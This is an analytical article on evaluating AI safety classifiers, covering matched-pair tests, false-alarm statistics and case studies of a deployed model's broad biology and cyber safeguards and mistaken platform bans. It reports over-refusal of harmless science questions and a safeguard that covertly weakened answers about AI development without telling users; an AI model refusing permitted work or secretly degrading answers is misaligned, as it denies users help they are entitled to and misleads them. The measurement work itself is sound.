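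At a threshold of 0.5, the main version caught 11 of 19 harmful replies written by the model GPT-6 Luna and flagged 70 of its 192 harmless ones. J was 0.21, down from 0.98 on the original test set. The intervals are wide, at 35% to 77% for the hit rate and 22% to 52% for the false-alarm rate, but performance was clearly far worse. One reason is that the labels in the original test set matched the presence of one fixed phrase, which a classifier that compares wording can easily detect.

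The mix of harmless requests explains most of the false alarms. The classifier flagged 71% of the replies that quoted or reused a record, but 2% of the others. If only 5% of the requests had been for copying, the overall rate would have been about 5.5% instead of 36%. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate in real email, because nobody knows how often users ask for copying.

Xiao then raised the threshold using a separate set of 192 harmless replies, none of which the classifier flagged at the new setting. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate on similar cases would be below about 1.6%. On harmless replies with new wording and record formats, the classifier flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%). At the higher threshold, it detected only one of Luna's 19 harmful replies (5.3%), so it was slightly less likely to flag a harmful reply than a new harmless one. With a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the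 same procedure also gave no false alarms in the first set, but 69 in 192 (36%) on the new replies.

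## Tests built from matched harmful and harmless versions

Test builders can use matched versions to find detectors that, like DonkeyRail, react mainly to wording. The harmless version keeps the harmful one's topic and vocabulary, so such a detector will flag both. A detector that responds to the harm itself will flag only the harmful version.

### XSTest and how developers use such sets now

The design comes from general research on language models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing a model on groups of very similar examples and giving credit for a group only if the model gets every example right. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots that refuse too much. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about violence in video games. Small edits produced 200 unsafe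 prompts, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". In four of the types, each unsafe prompt is the contrast for two safe ones.

If a full refusal counts as a flag, Meta's Llama 2 with its original instructions had a hit rate of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 38%, for a J of 0.615. GPT-4's rates were 97.5% and 6.4%, for a J of 0.91. Both models are long out of date, but the explanation for Llama 2's false alarms still matters. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a game but still refused to answer, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to particular words.

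Developers now use XSTest to measure the false alarms of separate safety classifiers. The classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a newer classifier and presents the difference as better recognition of harmless prompts. On 250 safe prompts, these rates amount to 12 and 10 false alarms. With a difference of only two prompts, the exact McNemar test cannot give a p-value below 0.5, so the difference is no evidence of improvement.

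Developers also train classifiers on matched versions. The training set for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open safety classifier, includes 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. It also lists 11,035 unsafe prompts under XSTest's name, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence about how this classifier handles unfamiliar wording. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows why training needs both versions. When its developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matched unsafe ones, the false-alarm rate halved but the hit rate fell by 17 points, apparently because the classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

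### What the pairs add to J

Suppose that a detector judges 200 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless version.

| Detector's verdicts | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Flags only the harmful version | 120 |
| Flags both | 40 |
| Flags neither | 35 |
| Flags only the harmless version | 5 |

The detector has 160 hits, for a hit rate of 80%, and 45 false alarms, for a false-alarm rate of 22.5%. A pair in which it flags both versions adds one hit and one false alarm, which cancel out in J. Only the pairs with different verdicts remain:

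J = (120 − 5) / 200 = 57.5%

The 95% margin of error is 7.5 points with the variance formula for paired cases and 8.0 if the pairing is ignored. The difference is small because the verdicts on the two versions are only weakly related. The classifier flagged both versions in 40 pairs, compared with the 36 expected if the verdicts were independent.

The detector judges 60% of pairs fully correctly. Subtracting J (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) from this figure gives 2.5%, the share of reversed pairs, in which the detector flags only the harmless version. A higher share of correct pairs isn't always an improvement, because if J stays the same, the share of reversed pairs rises equally. With hit and false-alarm rates of 80% and 22.5%, the share of correct pairs could be anywhere from 57.5% to 77.5%, but the highest value would require 40 reversed pairs (20%). *How Much Consistency Is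 Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) addresses a similar problem by comparing a model's consistency with the values possible for equally accurate models. Publishing the counts of all four pair outcomes is simpler, and readers can calculate the other figures from them.

Developers can also use the counts to look for the causes of errors. In 75 of the 200 pairs, the detector gave both versions the same verdict. The 40 pairs in which it flagged both may share words or topics that trigger it, while the 35 in which it flagged neither may involve harms that it doesn't recognise. *GuardianBench* (2026), which gives models a safe and an unsafe instruction for a robot in the same scene, found mostly the second problem. GPT-5.2 judged 96.9% of the safe instructions correctly, but it judged both instructions correctly in only 15.7% of the 1,512 pairs because it usually approved both.

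### Moving a worker in a photograph

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) used matched images to find out why AI models raise so many false alarms about construction sites. Each of the 355 pairs showed the same worker pasted into the same scene, once dangerously close to an excavator and once at a safe distance. The model Qwen2.5-VL flagged only the near image in 47 pairs, both images in 253, neither in 45 and only the far image in 10.

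The classifier's hit rate was 84.5%, but its false-alarm rate was 74.1%, so J, the difference between them, was only 10.4 points. The margin of error on J is 4.0 points when the pairing is taken into account and 5.9 points when it is ignored.

Qwen did respond to distance, giving the near image a higher danger score than the far one in 78.6% of pairs. But when Zhou compared near images with far images from all scenes, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.68. Scores differ too much between scenes for one threshold to work for all of them. In a run with lower-resolution images, even the best threshold would have given a J of only about 0.30.

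A third version of each scene, with no worker, helped to identify the cause. Qwen flagged 11% of the scenes with no worker, 76% of those with a distant worker and 85% of those with a worker close by. Adding a worker, even at a distance, therefore affected its verdict much more than moving the worker into danger. The second model, InternVL3.5, flagged every image when asked about danger, even those with an excavator and no worker, so its J was zero.

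The problem also appeared in unedited photographs. Among 140 that all showed workers and excavators, Qwen flagged 93% of the dangerous scenes and 89% of the safe ones. In the matched images, when asked directly, Qwen detected a worker in 69% of the near versions but only 55% of the far ones, so some of its correct "safe" verdicts may have come from overlooking the worker.

### Several harmless versions of one error

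One harmful case can have several harmless versions, each designed to expose a different shortcut. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether language models notice when an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. The positive cases were errors rather than harmful content, but hits and false alarms are calculated the same way. The test used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced, and a model was credited with a catch only if it gave the replacement as its reason.

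One set of correct answers cited the same old standards, but in response to questions about a date before the standards were replaced. Another set, the decoys, cited other old standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The table shows the results when judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Counts are out of 48, and differences are in percentage points.

| Judge | Errors caught | Decoys flagged | Difference | Earlier dates flagged | Difference |
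| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 8 | 79 | 0 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 6 | 77 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 9 | 58 | 3 | 71 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 6 | 52 | 0 | 65 |

The same judge's J can differ greatly depending on which harmless version the tester chooses. The 95% intervals against the decoys are wide, running from 67 to 90 points for GPT-5.5 and from 35 to 69 for Gemma.

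The earlier dates looked too easy for these four judges, but they exposed a serious fault in another judge. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 errors but also flagged 43 of the 48 answers with earlier dates, for a J of −2 points. It was flagging old documents regardless of the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to its instructions reduced these false alarms to five.

Matched versions also showed that a higher hit rate can come with more false alarms. In another part of the study, judges received a record of replacements with half its entries missing. GPT-5.5 caught 33 errors and flagged no decoys. When warned that the record was incomplete, it caught 47 errors but also flagged eight decoys. Its hit rate rose by 29 points, but the false alarms limited the rise in J to 12.5 points.

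### A control stream for drift alarms

Matching also works for detectors that watch a stream of cases, such as an alarm that goes off when a safety classifier's traffic changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested such an alarm in 800 runs with four classifiers. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, mostly harmful. A matching control stream had only ordinary harmless prompts.

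The alarm went off in all 800 runs, a detection rate of 100% if every alarm counts. In 68 runs it went off before the traffic changed, which leaves 732 valid detections (91.5%). The alarm also went off in 45 control streams. Counting a detection only if the alarm stayed silent in the matching control stream removed another 38 and left 694 (86.8%).

That figure is the share of pairs in which both versions were judged correctly. J is slightly lower, at 91.5 − 5.6 = 85.9 points, because in seven runs the alarm went off too early in the changing stream and also went off in the control.

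The controls matched the changing streams poorly. They ran for 500 prompts instead of 800, and alarms were off for the first 200 or 400 prompts, depending on the setting. If this also applied to the controls, a false alarm could occur on only 300 or 100 of their prompts, while the changing streams had 300 prompts after the change. Every control also contained the same 500 prompts, which Leong had used to set the thresholds. The 45 false alarms are therefore a poor basis for estimating the false alarm rate on new traffic.

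### Difficult cases and ordinary traffic

The main objection to matched versions is that users rarely send such difficult harmless prompts, so the measured false-alarm rate is not the one they will experience. XSTest supports this objection, because 13 of GPT-4's 16 false refusals came from 25 questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues accept that users are less likely to ask such questions. GPT-4's false-alarm rate was 6.4% on all 250 safe prompts but 1.3% on the other 225.

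Matched controls can also be easier to classify than real traffic. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

Matched versions are meant to find the cause of a detector's errors, not to estimate how often they occur in ordinary traffic. A false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary traffic doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or affect everyone who uses the word "kill". Matched versions can show this even if such requests are rare. They are less useful for showing that a detector is good. Röttger and colleagues warn that failing a type of prompt reveals a weakness, but passing it doesn't establish a general strength.

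Testers should therefore report false-alarm rates for both ordinary and matched harmless conversations, as the Gemini probe study did for ordinary and difficult prompts. Readers can then weight the two rates to match their own traffic. If the detector from the 200 pairs flags 1% of ordinary harmless conversations, its overall false-alarm rate would be 1.4% when 2% of harmless traffic resembles the matched versions, and almost 12% when half does. Similarly, the hit rate on a matched set is a poor predictor of how often the detector will catch attackers who adapt.

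### When the versions differ in more than harm

A matched pair identifies the cause of an error only if harmfulness is the sole difference between the two versions. If the harmful versions are longer, for example, a detector can score well by measuring length. It can also rely on writing style. In an early training set for *HaloGuard 2.0*, different language models wrote the harmful and harmless versions. The share of new pairs that the classifier judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 score across six other benchmarks improved by only 0.16, probably because it had learned to recognise which model wrote each version. The developers now use the same model to write both versions, keep their length and vocabulary similar, and have an independent judge check both labels.

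Automatic editing needs close inspection. Zhou rejected 420 of the first 500 image pairs, mostly because the worker was too small to identify, and then repaired many of them. The published counts of accepted pairs add up to 351, although the analysis uses 355. In Leong, the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. For one type of change, this left 200 of the 300 supposedly harmful examples with only harmless text. Those runs could test whether the alarm detected a change in traffic, but not whether it detected the harm.

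Some tests deliberately use loosely matched pairs. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs a request to pay an authorised invoice with a request for a bribe, to check whether a model that avoids the harmful action can still do legitimate work. The paper states that this is not a minimal-edit experiment. A model could tell such requests apart by topic alone.

Replacing a citation test's decoys can similarly change what the test measures. Shah and colleagues matched their decoys on title and date but not on the similarity of the abstracts. Among documents with near-identical titles, the median similarity between abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys. A judge could therefore catch most errors and avoid flagging most decoys by treating similar abstracts as a sign of replacement.

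Labels are especially open to dispute in these tests because matched versions lie close to the line between harmful and harmless. All four judges flagged one decoy in which a newer standard had introduced a new version of a protocol. The publisher considers the older standard to be in force, but a reader could reasonably prefer the newer one. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another safety classifier, found that a notable share of the classifier's false alarms depended on debatable labels and concluded that its true false-alarm rate was lower than measured. *HaloGuard 2.0* reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of its classifier and attributed 19.4% of them to wrong benchmark labels.

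Reviewers who recheck labels only where the detector appears wrong will miss the wrong labels that make its mistakes look correct, so the detector will look better than it is. Reviewers should label both versions without seeing the detector's verdicts, and testers should report results with and without the pairs on which reviewers disagree. Suppose the detector flagged both versions in 40 pairs, and reviewers disagreed about the harmless version in 10 of them. Leaving out those 10 pairs would lower the false-alarm rate from 22.5% to 18.4% and raise J from 57.5% to 60.5%.

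## What deployed classifiers reveal about false accusations

Unlike researchers with a labelled test set, a company that runs a detector on its users' conversations doesn't know which ones are harmful. It can count the conversations the detector flags, have people review some of them, and count the users who appeal successfully. It can work out a false-alarm rate from the flag count and the reviews, but appeals are a much poorer guide.

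### From flagged traffic to a false-alarm rate

With π as the prevalence, the flagged share of traffic, y, is again π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. The first term, the hits, can't be less than zero, so

FPR ≤ y / (1 − π)

In a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, detector A flags 20,830, or 2.083%. Even if every flag were a false alarm, its false-alarm rate would be 20,830 out of 999,000, or 2.085%. This upper limit is close to the true rate of 2% because so few of the flags are hits. On the original test set, where a sixth of the conversations were harmful, A flagged 15.8%, and the same calculation gives a limit of 19%, which is too loose to be useful. The company doesn't need to know π exactly, because even if 1% of the live conversations were harmful, the limit would rise only to 2.10%.

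Reviewing a random sample of flags gives an estimate of precision, P, and turns the limit into an estimate:

FPR = y(1 − P) / (1 − π)

Suppose reviewers read 500 of A's flags and find 20 harmful conversations. Precision is then about 4%, with an interval of 2.6% to 6.1%. This implies that A's false-alarm rate on that traffic is between 1.96% and 2.03%, a much narrower range than the 1.3% to 3.1% from the labelled test of 1,000 harmless conversations. Live traffic can therefore measure false alarms better than most tests do, as long as the reviewers judge correctly and the sample is random. If they read only the highest-scoring flags, they will overestimate precision.

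### Misses stay out of sight

Reviewing flagged conversations doesn't show how much harm the detector missed. Detector A's 850 hits could be 85% of 1,000 harmful conversations or 8.5% of 10,000, and reviewers would see much the same queue either way.

To tell these apart, the company has to read unflagged conversations. A misses 150 harmful conversations among the 979,170 it doesn't flag, or about one in 6,500, so a random sample of 5,000 has a 46% chance of containing none. If the sample contained none, the company could conclude from the rule of three only that A missed at most about 590 harmful conversations in the million, which would put its hit rate at 59% or higher. The company would have to read some 260,000 conversations to estimate the number of misses to within about 30%.

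Concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold takes less reading. If 100 of the 150 misses were among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, reading a quarter of those conversations would find about 25 misses. But a well-disguised attack may score as low as a request for a recipe, and this method would rarely find it.

Such sampling requires the company to keep harmless people's conversations. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for all traffic on Claude Fable 5, partly to find new attacks and partly to identify false positives. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private questions under the rule.

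### Why appeals understate wrongful flags

A wrongful flag appears in the appeal statistics only if the user learns of it, appeals and wins. Suppose that 5% of wrongly flagged users appeal and that reviewers grant 60% of those appeals. A's 19,980 false alarms would lead to about 600 successful appeals. Dividing 600 by all 20,830 flags would suggest that 3% of the flags were wrong, when 96% were.

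The success rate of appeals isn't a reliable measure of precision either. It could overstate the share of flags that are wrong if people who know they broke the rules don't appeal, or understate it if the system that reviews appeals repeats the detector's mistakes.

Users can't appeal against a flag they don't know about. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while an invisible one could be narrower and have "very few false positives" (quoted in Willison 2026,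 *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

The 0.03% figure limits the average false-alarm rate, but the rate could be much higher for the people most affected. If one request in 1,000 concerned AI development, the safeguard could have weakened the answers to 30% of those requests. Users couldn't have contradicted the claim about false positives, because they couldn't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary poor one.

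### What "under 5%" counted

Fable 5's other safeguards were visible from its launch on 9 June 2026. Classifiers screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request "fell back" to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions had at least one fallback.

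It is easy to confuse this figure with two smaller ones.

| Figure | Unit | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | Sessions | Fallbacks under Fable 5's visible safeguards at launch |
| About 0.03% | "Traffic", not defined further | Fable 5's limits on help with frontier AI development |
| 0.05% | Queries | Refusals by the earlier weapons classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested |

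The first and last figures differ by a factor of 100, but they describe different systems and use different units. If every session had 20 requests, fallbacks in 5% of sessions could mean that anywhere from 0.25% of requests (one per affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions) fell back. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi restated the figure as safeguards firing about 5% of the time on a user's queries, which is the top of that range. Anthropic's announcement gave no rate per request.

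The 5% also depends on who uses the model. If biologists stop using Fable 5 because it keeps sending their questions to Opus, the flagged share of sessions will fall even if the classifier has not improved.

### Complaints and outside tests

Users soon found harmless requests that triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a switch to the weaker model after the question "What is protein?", although Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared. The developer Osmani lost access to Fable 5 for a request about a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data. When the model returned in July after a suspension, people posted screenshots of flagged questions about mitochondria, unsolved problems in cancer research and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit collected these in *Claude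 Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The user who asked about mitochondria still got a basic answer along with the notice. Other users reported sessions that stopped mid-task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

These complaints show that the classifiers flagged elementary science, but people post the most absurd examples, and nobody knows how many similar questions went through. Benchmark results are more informative because the testers chose their questions without regard to what Fable 5 would block. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and another testing firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

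Vals AI's scores also show that blocking varied widely between benchmarks. It scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The GPQA Diamond gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the set. If the questions are harmless, as exam questions nearly always are, the false-alarm rate for graduate science is at least that high.

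However, some refusals may have come from the model itself. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, a classifier block and a refusal by the model both appear as a "refusal", and a separate category field identifies the classifier responsible. Testers who don't record this field can't be certain that a classifier caused a refusal.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, are harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks Opus took over, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average across tasks, Opus took over only about 15% of them, so the 35% probably counts something other than takeovers.

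### Harmless requests that the rules tell the classifier to block

Some of these flags were classifier errors, and others were correct under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic calls a flag a "false positive" when the content is outside the classifier's intended scope. Its biology rules put virology, toxicology and molecular design within that scope, even when the purpose is medical. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless request and sends it to Opus, that flag therefore counts as correct. Training the classifier better wouldn't help this researcher. Anthropic would have to change the rules or, as it plans to do, give verified researchers separate access.

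Suppose reviewers read 100 requests flagged by a biology classifier and find 2 attempts at misuse, 38 legitimate dual-use requests and 60 ordinary questions. The classifier's precision is 40% if the label is "within scope" and 2% if it is "harmful". A company that publishes a precision or a false-alarm rate has to say which label its reviewers used.

The 60 ordinary questions are harder to classify because some may fall within Anthropic's deliberate safety margin. In the notice on flagged messages, Anthropic told users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". Flagging a question within that margin is a false positive even by Anthropic's definition, but the company chose the setting that produced it.

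Anthropic accepted so many false alarms mainly because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and the company expected skilled attackers to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A more precise classifier also needed further research, and waiting for it would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

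This is a reasonable case for releasing the model with a broad classifier. A miss could do enormous harm, while a false alarm in Anthropic's apps usually meant an answer from a slightly weaker model. False alarms were worse for developers using the API, who got no answer at all unless they had enabled the fallback. thezvi adds that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 with 5% fallbacks was using Opus for everything. But releasing the model this way could be better than not releasing it even if the threshold was badly chosen. Judging the threshold requires knowing how many more attacks the classifier caught by flagging questions like "What is protein?", which Anthropic didn't publish.

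In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new version of its cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that this version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The report gives no false-alarm rate for either version. The hit rate covers only that one technique, which by Anthropic's account had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic later chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, citing the newer model's greater cyber capabilities.

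### What an 85% cut can support

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic's page reports an 85% cut in all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones, not just false positives. It describes the drop in false positives only as substantial.

The drop in false positives depends on how many of the earlier fallbacks were correct and how many of those the new version kept. The table shows the two extremes, assuming the same traffic before and after.

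| Share of earlier fallbacks that were correct | Cut in false alarms if the update kept every hit | Cut in false alarms if it lost every hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| 10% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 82.4% |

If correct fallbacks were rare, the figure supports the conclusion that false alarms fell by about 85%, whatever happened to the hit rate. That is a large improvement for ordinary users.

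An 85% cut in false alarms doesn't establish whether the classifier became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the old version caught 99% of harmful biology requests and flagged 95% of harmless ones, for a J (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) of 0.04. The cut lowers the false-alarm rate to about 14%. If the new version catches 95% of harmful requests, J rises to 0.81. But ignoring 85% of the old flags at random would have produced the same cut, with a hit rate of 15% and a J of less than 0.01. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but it published no hit rate, and its assurance that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research is consistent with a hit rate of either 99% or 80%.

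Together, that assurance and the 85% cut imply that dual-use and harmful requests were a small minority of the earlier biology fallbacks, probably not much more than 15%. The update left 15% of the fallbacks. If 40% of the earlier ones had been within scope, the new version could have kept at most 37.5% of those, too few to say that it generally triggers on such requests. Most of the requests that the earlier classifier stopped were therefore outside its intended scope, as Anthropic defines it.

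Anthropic also left out the absolute rates. If the earlier version blocked almost every biology query, as it did at launch, an 85% cut would leave about 15% of those queries falling back. A user who asks only about symptoms should see far fewer fallbacks than that, and a virologist would see little change.

### When the flag leads to a ban

A mistaken ban does far more damage than a switch to a weaker model, and it usually comes with an accusation. In November 2026 Google suspended the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, telling him that a computer program or bot might have created it. He lost access to his email and photographs as well as the coding tool he was using. Google restored the account after senior staff noticed the case. It said an automated scan had caused the suspension by mistake and that his use of AI had nothing to do with it, according to TechRadar's *Google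 admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Google promised to improve the scan and speed up appeals by expanding text-message verification. The published report of this classifier error doesn't include the number of suspensions or successful appeals, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

A bug in the safety systems of Discord, a chat platform, may have caused around 8,200 erroneous bans since May (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). A ban caused by a software fault affects the user in the same way as a classifier's false alarm, but it needs a different fix. If the bug was outside the classifier, changing the threshold wouldn't have prevented the bans, and testing the classifier on labelled cases wouldn't have found the bug. Calculating a false-alarm rate from these bans would also require the number of innocent accounts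 that the system checked.

Meta's bans show how an appeal system can hide errors. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Because her appeal failed, her ban would look correct in a count of successful appeals. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. If the hackers posted it, the classifier may have judged the content correctly while Meta accused the wrong person. She recovered the accounts only after the *New York Times* intervened.

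More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had made the five bans the newspaper asked about. If "mistakes" means wrongful bans, the new tools are better on both rates. If it also includes missed violations, wrongful bans may not have fallen. Suppose human staff catch 80 of 100 violations and wrongly ban 40 people, making 60 mistakes. AI tools that catch 88 violations and wrongly ban the same 40 people make 52 mistakes, which matches both of Meta's percentages without any reduction in wrongful bans.
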